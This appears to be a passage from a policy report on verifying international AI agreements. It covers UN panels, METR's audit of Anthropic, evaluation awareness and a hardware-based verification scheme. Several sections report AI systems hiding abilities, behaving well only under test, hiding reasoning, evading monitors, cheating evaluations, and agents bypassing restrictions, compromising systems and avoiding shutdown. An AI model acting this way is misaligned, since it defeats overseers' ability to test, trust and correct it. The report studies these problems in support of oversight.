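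The Panel finds that most member states depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit, and that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models. If these countries joined a verification agreement, they could not judge the evidence themselves, so they would have to trust one of the leading AI powers or share the cost of a common technical staff. The IAEA provides such a staff in the nuclear field, and 182 states have signed its comprehensive safeguards agreements. The Panel's finding is a good argument for a similar staff for AI, though the Panel does not argue for one and its mandate would not let it recommend an agency.

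The Panel also reports that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. This is at least some evidence of "the prospect of uncontrollable" AI, one of the developments that the Advisory Body thought might justify an agency. The Advisory Body left member states to decide when an agency was justified.

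### Can the Panel be independent and still persuade governments?

When the Panel presented its report, a journalist asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. According to the United Nations transcript of the briefing, co-chair Yoshua Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role, and that doing so would politicise its work and make it harder to provide scientific evidence. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, said that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it made no recommendations.

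The same restraint would not prevent the Panel from studying verification. The Panel could assess, as a question of fact, how likely a set of power meters is to detect a hidden training run, without recommending that anyone install them. The answer could still be politically awkward, since it might show that a particular state could cheat undetected.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the wider dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Scientists need freedom from governments for their findings to be credible, but findings produced in complete isolation may not be much use to policymakers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deals with this by giving governments a formal role in choosing the questions, reviewing drafts and approving the summaries,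 while the experts remain responsible for the evidence. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, whereas the Scientific Panel reports every year and decides the content itself.

Governments disagreed about this independence when they negotiated the resolution. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and a greater role in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence the Panel. Governments agreed much more on keeping technology companies from influencing it, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so this account may favour their case.

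The Panel's support staff are also contested. Oweke says states did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, but the Scientific Panel lists that office as its coordinator. The Panel says that the staff who help with drafting answer to it on content. Its donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. A week after the preliminary report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the Panel's independence. Dignum had been a member of the Advisory Body, which first proposed a scientific panel.

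The IPCC's procedure could help with verification because a government that had approved a statement calling a method reliable would find it harder to reject the method's results when they were unfavourable. But the procedure is probably too slow for AI. If the largest training runs kept doubling in size every six months, they could grow a thousandfold or more over a six-year assessment cycle.

Without government approval, the Panel's influence depends more on who its members are. They include two Americans and two Chinese, so if they all agreed that a method for counting chips was sound, both governments would have some reason to listen. On less settled questions, the Panel may reach only weak agreement. Ressa described the preliminary report as the minimum that all 40 members could accept, and experts' estimates of when hardware could support verification range from two years to never.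 The Panel's mandate allows it to document disagreements, which might be more useful on that question than a weak consensus.

### The Geneva Dialogue and the Manchester Compact

Governments can make the recommendations that the Panel cannot. Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes as closing the gaps between countries in AI, building capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally. The list does not include verifying agreements between states.

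Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the preparatory consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable if most states cannot inspect the AI systems they already use. In Geneva, the American representative emphasised adoption and economic growth, and the EU called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The Secretary-General opened the meeting by again calling for controls on autonomous weapons, although military AI is outside the Dialogue's mandate.

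The Dialogue has little time to take up verification. Tanner and colleagues note that its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Meanwhile, the two leading AI powers are building separate groups. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.

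In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could mean auditors reviewing a company's safety tests or foreign inspectors entering a data centre. Governments would find it much easier to agree to the auditors, but reviewing safety tests alone would not show one country whether another had secretly trained a forbidden model.

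The G20 is not subject to the restriction on military AI in resolution 79/325. It also has some experience creating institutions that watch for shared dangers, having set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to monitor risks to the world's financial system. The Advisory Body named that board, alongside the IAEA, as a model for monitoring severe risks from AI.

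## Checking claims about how a model behaves

If state B declares that a building holds 10,000 AI chips, state A's inspectors can go in and count them all. A claim that a model is safe is much harder to check, because it is a prediction about how the model will respond to every request it might ever receive, and inspectors can only try a sample.

Inspectors who distrust a sample of chips can count the rest, but nobody can run every conversation a model might have, so tests can cover only a sample. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After ten thousand such trials, that limit is about 0.03%, which still allows up to about 300 failures a day in a service that handles a million conversations a day. This result holds only if the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in tests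 as it does afterwards.

A and B would also have to agree on what "safe" means, since a model may refuse to help with a biological weapon and still be good at breaking into computers. The claim can go out of date quickly, because B could fine-tune the model a week after the test or connect it to tools the testers never saw.

### The Scientific Advisory Board on deceptive AI

The UN Scientific Advisory Board published *AI Deception* on 19 March 2026, nine months after its verification brief. The Board defines AI deception as an AI system misleading people or other systems about what it knows, intends or can do. This definition excludes ordinary mistakes and hallucinations, in which a model makes something up. The Board's examples include flattering users who are wrong, hiding abilities, concealing reasoning, and appearing well-behaved during an evaluation.

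According to the Board, deceptive behaviour has already appeared in both specialised and general-purpose models, some of them widely used. The Board suggests this may happen because training accidentally rewards deception, because a model picks it up from its training data, or because deception helps a system reach a goal or avoid correction or shutdown. The brief's reading list consists mainly of surveys, primers and policy papers, so the brief is best read as a summary of existing research.

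A verifier should worry most about hidden abilities and good behaviour that lasts only as long as the test. Suppose B's model scores badly on A's test of dangerous biological knowledge. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have it and not show it. A would need separate evidence to tell which, such as the same model solving a similar problem in other circumstances. The Board's definition depends on what a system knows and intends, which nobody can observe directly.

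The Board considers three ways to detect deception: analysing the text a model produces, testing it from outside as a black box, and inspecting its internal workings. It concludes that none is sufficient on its own. B could allow the first two without sharing the model's weights, its most valuable secret, but internal inspection requires access to them. Developers can also try to prevent deception through better incentives in training, training methods that encourage truthfulness, and limits on a system's autonomy and access. The Board warns that systems may adapt to these measures.

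It recommends stronger international cooperation, shared evaluation standards, and action before more deceptive systems come into wide use. Shared standards would help A and B compare results, but if the two states publish their tests, developers can train models to pass them. If A keeps its test secret, B has to let a test it has never seen run on its most valuable model. Confidential computing might solve this problem, but it has the weaknesses that the Board described in 2025.

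### The Scientific Panel's brief on AI agents

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI approached the problem from an actual failure in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published in September 2026. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity work bypassed their restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, and the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

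The Panel used disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and wider research. Its main conclusion about assurance is that stopping this incident does not show that people could stop a more capable agent. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. It considers more serious the possibility that companies' current training methods can give agents unintended aims, leading them to knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. If so, safeguards that work today may fail once agents can understand and plan around them. The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

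Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, calls for "system-level assurance", which covers both the AI and the system around it. A certificate for a model would mean little unless it also specified which networks the model could reach, what permissions it had and who was watching it. B could change any of these after the inspectors left. But some of these facts are much easier to establish than a model's goals. For example, an inspector can check whether a test network is connected to the internet.

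The Panel also finds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. States therefore have good reason to share incident reports, as aviation authorities do, although the reports would contain only what companies noticed and chose to disclose.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treats a corporate failure as a technical puzzle. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They say the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also think the Panel's language shifts blame from the company to the model, and that the Panel reads too much into the text agents produce by treating that text as a record of a humanlike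 mind's thoughts. They would rely more on legal liability. The Panel discusses liability but says it is difficult to apply to advanced AI, because courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and some losses could be too large for one firm to cover.

The objection is useful for verification because a company's conduct leaves records. An auditor is much more likely to find out whether OpenAI isolated its test systems properly than whether a model has a hidden goal. The Panel accepts part of the objection when it says that basic precautions were missing. But liability requires a court with power over the company, and the process usually starts after the harm. It would do little for state A, which wants to know whether B can control its agents and has no court in which to sue B. The verification problem is also the same whether or not an agent has anything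 like a mind, because a test result is misleading if the agent behaves differently outside the test.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was checking a claim about the company's progress, not trying to certify that any model was safe, but few outside audits of an AI developer have been as thorough.

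*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. It had access to internal data on several stages of training, the compute each used, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR called the access unprecedented.

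*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR worked from records and interviews instead. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

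Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of about 1.3 times or 3 times. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up. Staff impressions would have been a poor substitute for this work. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own jobs.

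Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

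METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa writes, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement gave a misleading impression of how close the company was to the threshold of two, though it may have been accurate.

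METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

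METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that the report relied on a survey of model use whose sample and questions made it weak evidence.

### Why this would be harder between rival states

The Anthropic assessment needed only a small team, so cost would not stop states from doing something similar. Consent is a bigger obstacle. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion. A company is free to do that in a voluntary audit. But if B could cancel any check it found uncomfortable, A would learn little, so an agreement would have to say which requests B may refuse and what A may infer from a refusal.

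Anthropic's reason for the redactions would also become much stronger between rival states. Anthropic feared helping other developers, and here those developers would be the ones asking for the evidence. A could send its own experts, but they might take home methods worth years of research. A could instead rely on a neutral auditor, but it would then have to accept the auditor's judgement on evidence it could not see. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A secure program can compare a number with a limit without revealing the number, but it helps much less when experts have to argue about what the number means.

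METR's independence would need more protection in such a setting too. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An international inspectorate with its own budget and a legal right of entry would depend less on companies' goodwill.

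Active cheating is the harder problem. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews for its non-public evidence. METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer that was trying to game the review. A state that had decided to break an agreement would do just that, and could coach or threaten the employees whom the auditors wanted to interview.

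Some American commentators want Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, and Mowshowitz endorses the proposal. That would be a remedy within the United States, but the American and Chinese governments cannot subpoena each other's companies.

The spread in METR's estimate also suggests that an agreement limiting how much AI speeds up progress would be hard to verify. If two states promised not to let AI more than double their rate of progress, an honest auditor with excellent access might report a best estimate of a doubling but be unable to rule out a factor of 1.3 or 3. The state under suspicion could then claim to be complying, while the other could use the same evidence to claim a breach. A limit on the number of chips or the size of a training run would leave less room for this dispute.

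### When a model suspects a test

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to recognise that it is probably being tested. The usual evidence is in the reasoning the model writes before answering, which may include a remark that the situation looks artificial. The worry is that a model that recognises a test will behave better than it would in ordinary use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which AISI published in December 2026, reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

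Suppose a model passes 1,000 trials without a failure, which would normally put its failure rate below about 0.3%. If it always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of trials, only the other 40 trials show how it behaves otherwise. Forty trials without a failure can only rule out a failure rate above about 7% when the model does not suspect a test.

That is a worst case, because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is, and it may behave well whether or not it considers this. If the model suspected a test just as often with ordinary customers, the test results would also be more representative of real use than the 96% suggests.

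The online essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found so much suspicion of being tested that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Researchers later examined the internals of a newer model, Mythos, and found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning. Counting the remarks in which a model voices suspicion may therefore miss some cases where it recognises a test.

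Written reasoning is also becoming less useful in other ways. AISI found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

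Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that finds a loophole in a difficult task may get credit for solving it. An inspector therefore has to check high scores for cheating and low scores for concealment.

When models can recognise tests, testers can make the tests more realistic or examine the model's internal activity. Apollo Research (2026) explains that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires evaluation methods that minimise the risk of a model deliberately underperforming, and safety margins for what the tests may have missed. Apollo argues that evaluators need deeper access because models recognise tests. That seems reasonable between allies, but between rivals it worsens the conflict between openness and secrecy,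 because inspectors will ask to see more of a model's internal activity as models get better at recognising external tests.

### Was the test genuine, and was it the right test?

Two things can go wrong when B reports that its model passed a safety test, and they need largely different remedies. B may not have run the declared test on the declared model, or the test may not measure what matters.

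The test was genuine if B ran the agreed program on the model that it later released. B might instead have tested a weaker model or used only the easier half of the questions. Records, witnesses and signed statements from hardware can help to establish what happened, and researchers are working on technical proof that an evaluation is authentic.

Even when every record is in order, the parties may still disagree about whether the test was any good. A genuine result could come from a model that recognised the test, or from questions that had little to do with real danger. Better records would not solve these problems, which require research on the tests themselves.

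Both problems appear in METR's work at Anthropic. METR did not run the unreleased models, so it depended on the company's benchmark records. It also had to decide what those benchmarks meant. Its main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's models are close to the top scores on many of these tests, which leaves less room to measure further progress. Most of this uncertainty would have remained even if METR had had complete access to authentic records.

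Negotiators can make their task easier by choosing commitments that depend mainly on whether something happened. An auditor could plausibly check a commitment such as "B will run these tests before releasing a model, and will give the results to the inspectors." Checking "B will not release a dangerous model" also depends on how good the tests are. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. They are probably right about many steps, but a developer can follow every required step and still produce an unsafe model.

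### What the White House Accord's auditors could confirm

Outside auditors are about to become more common in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the Accord covers current systems too. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

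The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. Until the standards exist, an auditor could compare a company's conduct with the company's own policies, but not with a common minimum.

With reasonable access, auditors could confirm that a safety team exists, has staff and can delay a release. They could trace a released model back through the company's records to see whether the company ran the tests it listed on that version. They could look for employees' warnings that nobody followed up. They could also compare a public risk report with the private one, as METR did in August's case. This may be the most valuable of these checks because the public has no other way to make it.

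Verifiers could not confirm that a model is safe, and they would have trouble showing that it had behaved naturally in its tests. They also could not easily rule out that the company had kept another model out of its records. To find such a model, they would need a full account of the company's compute, which is close to the check that Anthropic dropped.

The credibility of the audits will depend largely on the contracts. The companies will choose the auditors and may pay them, and even METR, which took no money from Anthropic, worried about losing access. A favourable report would be more credible if the contract let the auditor disclose every refusal and every important redaction; METR was able to disclose redactions. China would still have to trust auditors hired by American companies, and the announced deadlines give it no right to see their findings.

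## The Oxford report

On 3 July 2025, three weeks after the Scientific Advisory Board's brief, Harack and colleagues published the Oxford report, which the Board had cited in draft. The Board had briefly suggested a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. The Oxford report explains what this data centre would do, what equipment each state would need at home to make it useful, and which agreements would be hard to verify even with both in place.

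### Assuming the worst

Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem hard. They assume that:

- developers can spread the training of a large model over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors cannot look only at the biggest sites;
- better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do;
- armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work;
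- future treaties may have to regulate that secret work in detail.

The Oxford report also assumes that a state will cheat whenever it thinks it can get away with it. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. For example, if training across many sites turned out to be inefficient, a state that wanted a very large model would have to build a very large data centre, which its rivals could see in satellite images.

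The Oxford report is less pessimistic about hardware. It predicts that specialised AI chips will stay far ahead of ordinary processors for AI work. If the processors in gaming computers caught up, inspectors would have to account for a vast number of consumer devices.

The 27 authors also did not build the scheme or test it against an attacker. They drew on existing research and informal discussions across several disciplines.

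### Five families of agreement

The report sorts possible agreements into five families by what states would need to verify. The fifth, regulation, takes up two rows below because the report gives two very different verdicts on it. The INF Treaty, which appears in both rows, is the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of nuclear missiles.

| Family | Example | What states would check | Closest precedent | Verdict in 2025, and after five years of serious effort |
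|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | States share what they learn about AI risks | The information is genuine and complete, and the recipient protects it | The World Health Organization's rules on reporting health emergencies | Verifiable at both dates, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse |
| Transfer resources | One state supplies another with AI chips | The chips arrive unaltered, and the recipient does not resell or divert them | Civil nuclear trade under IAEA safeguards | Verifiable at both dates, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse |
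| Pool resources | States contribute to a joint AI project | The project uses the contributions as agreed | The European Coal and Steel Community | Verifiable at both dates |
| Prepare for emergencies | A shared system detects dangerous AI computations and responds | The system sees the relevant computations, and its alarms are genuine | None close | Not in 2025; maybe after five years |
| Regulate data centres | States limit the models that anyone may train | Which data, code and models the chips actually ran | INF inspections, but only for buildings and equipment | Not in 2025; yes after five years |
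| Regulate AI weapons | States restrict what an autonomous weapon may do | Which model is in the weapon, and how the army uses it | Equipment that checked missiles under the INF Treaty | Very limited in 2025; limited after five years |

Knowledge and chips are hard to take back. A recipient can rarely prove that nobody copied a file or passed on a chip, so these agreements depend mainly on how much misuse the sender can tolerate. Recipients may also worry that the sender could use the technology against them. When the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear weapons, the Pakistani government feared that the Americans could use it to stop Pakistan from firing them. A state that imports AI chips might similarly fear a hidden off switch.

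The Oxford report rates pooling most favourably because members of a joint institution can normally see how it uses their money and equipment. The European Coal and Steel Community pooled two industries that were central to military power. However, some proposals for a joint AI project would also ban everyone else from building the same kind of AI, and checking that ban would be as difficult as checking compliance with any other regulation of data centres.

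A shared emergency system would need deep access to other states' computations and power over them. An enemy could misuse a switch that shuts down dangerous AI, for instance to cripple a rival during a war. If several states could veto the switch's use, it might never work when needed, which Harack and colleagues compare to the problem of the veto in the UN Security Council.

### Equipment at home and a data centre on neutral ground

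To verify rules on data centres, Harack and colleagues want states to be able to prove exactly what their chips computed without showing the computation to anyone. They call this verifiable confidential computing. No existing system does this, but they think states could come close.

The method depends on cryptographic commitments, which work like the digital fingerprints in the Board's audit trails. Each is a short string computed from a file. In practice, nobody can recover the file from the string or find a different file that gives the same string. If B sends A the string today and brings the file to a neutral checker next month, the checker can recompute the string and confirm that B has not changed the file.

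**B's data centre.** B has to prove that the building contains only the declared machines, connected as declared. A's inspectors check this before work begins. The two sides then install cameras and other sensors that could detect tampering but not what the chips are doing. Inspectors return when B replaces broken parts, when A challenges something, and at random times. They should learn few secrets, because a visitor to a data centre sees little beyond the layout, the machines and the cables. Inspectors could not often examine all of the world's millions of AI chips, so between visits A would depend on the sensors and tamper-evident seals.

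Simple recording devices on B's internal network and outside connections keep a full copy of the traffic for B and send A only the commitments. A needs proof that the devices record everything that matters, and B needs proof that they leak nothing. The two states could make the devices together in a factory that uses older chip technology, or one side could build them from chips simple enough for the other to examine. If the two sides could not both trust a single design, each could install its own device and they could compare the commitments. Only B's device would keep the underlying data.

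If either A or B took a device away to test it, the other might suspect tampering. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest a joint laboratory where engineers from both sides examine equipment together. They also favour publishing designs and paying outsiders who find flaws.

Confidential computing could produce the commitments instead, using features that some AI chips already have. If both systems ran side by side, a cheater would have to defeat both.

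The two sides would check the recorded work in a **neutral data centre**. A third country or an international institution would host it, but A and B would both inspect and guard it. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might keep the right to wipe its machines in an attack. The centre would have to prove that it ran the agreed checks on B's real data, released only the result and deleted the rest. States could build several centres in different countries, so that they could recheck a disputed result at another centre and no host could threaten to shut down the whole system.

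B would want to read A's checking software before it ran, but A would want to keep some of its tests hidden. B might then suspect that the hidden tests were meant to extract its secrets. The two sides could run further tests on the hidden tests, or compare them with public tests whose purpose everyone understands. Harack and colleagues leave open whether this would fully solve the problem.

### One training run, from declaration to result

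Suppose B declares a training run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP under its promise to A not to exceed 10^27. The check could go like this:

1. B writes a training plan that contains the data, the code, the settings and the source of the random numbers that will set the model's starting weights. It sends A a commitment to the plan.
2. B trains the model in its own data centre. The recording hardware sends A a stream of commitments, and B keeps the full record, including copies of the weights at different stages.
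3. B sends the record, encrypted, to the neutral centre. Software there recomputes the commitments and compares them with those A already has. If B has altered or left out a file, they will not match.
4. The software checks that the recorded steps really lead to the finished model, for instance by re-running some of them. It also adds up the operations and compares the total with the limit.
5. A and B both receive the result, and the centre deletes B's data.

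B might try to cheat by training one model with 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and declaring it as two models of 6 × 10^26 each. The starting weights would reveal this, because B's supposed second model would begin with weights that had already been through half the training instead of weights from the declared random source, as in an honest new run. B could also split the run into a thousand small jobs. Harack and colleagues think random checks on small jobs would be enough to catch a large run hidden this way.

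The check in this example comes after training, so B could finish a forbidden model before A found out. To prevent that, the hardware could stay locked until B's plan passed inspection. Another option is to encrypt the finished model with two keys, one from each side, so that B could not use it until A was satisfied. B would then have a strong reason to clear up any doubts, because it would have paid for a model it could not run. But A could abuse this power by refusing to unlock an expensive model until B met other demands. B would probably accept the arrangement only if it had the same power over A's models.

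Software may not settle every case. As a last resort, A and B could let a human assessor examine the disputed material inside the neutral centre and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". The assessor might signal the answer with a flag that both sides could see from outside. But nobody can wipe a person's memory, so for the most sensitive secrets the assessor might have to live in isolation for years afterwards. Harack and colleagues consider such isolation unworkable in most cases.

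A more important gap is that the scheme cannot, on its own, verify work in which a model uses the internet or other outside tools, because data could enter or leave through them. This limitation matters more than it did in 2025 because companies now train and run AI agents for long tasks with many tools. A and B could keep agents inside the verified data centre, but the agents would then lose much of their usefulness.

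### Why the estimate is "a few years"

Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". They estimate that a crash programme could provide politically workable checks at a small number of key data centres in about a year. More robust checks covering more compute would take one to three years of intense effort. The recording devices might take only several months, far less time than new features on the AI chips would.

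These estimates depend on unsolved problems. The secret keys in existing AI chips may or may not survive an attack by a state, and nobody has shown that the recording hardware can keep up with a large data centre. Both versions of the scheme also need a suitable neutral data centre, and Harack and colleagues say it is "not yet fully clear" that one is possible.

The one-year figure is hard to reconcile with what the Oxford report says about security. The report says there is no known civilian AI data centre that experts believe could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and it predicts that reaching that level of security will take years. A system built in one year might give states some reassurance about commercial AI, but it probably would not protect military secrets.

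According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), confidential computing already allows some limited checks for less sensitive work. The initiative doubts that, without further investment, industry will reach the level of security that states demand in arms control. The estimate of a few years therefore runs from when governments commit money and engineers, not from the report's date. In April 2026, Harack was still arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing secrets.

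### Why weapons are harder

Rules on how people use AI are generally harder to verify than rules on training. A request to find a flaw in a computer system could come from the system's owner or from a criminal, and checking which means looking at private information. Fine-tuning is also difficult to control, because it takes little compute. The difficulties are greatest for AI in weapons and other devices that move around.

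Harack and colleagues consider several ways to verify a rule on autonomous weapons. A country could show that the AI in its drone has no connection to the trigger, or that the drone's processor is too weak for full autonomy. Either would probably reveal part of the drone's design, and almost any detail could help an enemy develop countermeasures. An AI elsewhere could also send the signal to fire, so a drone that passed inspection might still be part of an automated system.

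Another option is to approve a model in a data centre and then prove that the drone contains it. But B could install a different model after the inspectors left. A locked device that accepted only the approved model would prevent this, but it would block the frequent software updates that armies rely on. The device would also have to protect the model from A, which might recover it from battlefield wreckage.

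B could instead keep a log of how it used the drone, send commitments as it went along, and let a neutral body examine the full log after the war. This needs no speculative technology, but the examination would come too late to stop a violation, and a human examiner would learn about B's operations. Software could examine the log without exposing those secrets, but only if someone managed to turn the laws of war into rules a computer could check. The verdict of "limited" after five years is therefore due as much to military secrecy as to engineering.

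Military data centres may be more manageable. Harack and colleagues suggest putting AI chips in a shipping container, inspecting and sealing it in a joint facility, and letting B move it to a secret location. Encrypted messages would assure A that nobody had opened the container and that the chips were following the rules. A might still try to find the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and timing the reaction of the container's sensors. Shielding and less precise sensors would make that harder. B would also have to bring the container back for repairs or leave broken chips unrepaired. The proposal is highly speculative, but it at least addresses an army's fear of revealing where its computers are.

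### Hidden flaws, unknown costs and cooperation without trust

An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. Engineers know of no way to examine all of them without destroying the chip, or to prove that a second chip is identical to the one they examined. Testing a sample will not help if a single altered chip can leak the secrets of a larger system.

Harack and colleagues respond by trying not to rely on the AI chips. The chips do the heavy computing inside a sealed enclosure, while simpler devices that both sides can inspect record what goes in and out. The simpler devices are slower, and chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, so it may be more practical to record only the traffic between groups of dozens or hundreds of chips.

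This answer works better for B's data centre than for the neutral one, which still needs confidential computing, or something close to it, to keep each side's data from the other. That means trusting a complex chip. Joint guards can prevent people from tampering with the chip, but they cannot find a flaw that its maker put there. Cutting the centre off from outside networks would leave a compromised chip with few ways to send secrets out, but it would make it harder for A and B to monitor the building remotely.

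Cost is harder to assess, because Harack and colleagues do not estimate what the scheme would cost and list the cost of the recording hardware as an open question. States would pay for equipment and inspectors, and might also face slower computing and longer repairs. They could save money by starting with the most powerful chips and accepting less certainty about the rest. Domestic regulators could also use the same equipment, which would spread the cost. These savings are sensible, but without a cost estimate nobody can say whether the agreement would be worth it.

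The scheme also depends on rivals building and guarding things together before they trust each other. Harack and colleagues point out that American and Soviet technical teams cooperated on nuclear verification during the Cold War. Work on the INF Treaty's special inspection equipment began years before the two governments signed, and the treaty was the first nuclear arms agreement with verification that went beyond what each side could observe on its own. But it covered a narrow class of missiles, while an agreement on AI would reach into a large commercial industry. Harack and colleagues also acknowledge that, on a pessimistic reading, states have never significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute.

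States can start funding research, tracking AI chips and developing their own tests without an agreement. They can also keep AI data centres away from advanced weapons, since a government that puts both on the same site may later have to turn inspectors away or move the equipment.

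## The "six layers" report

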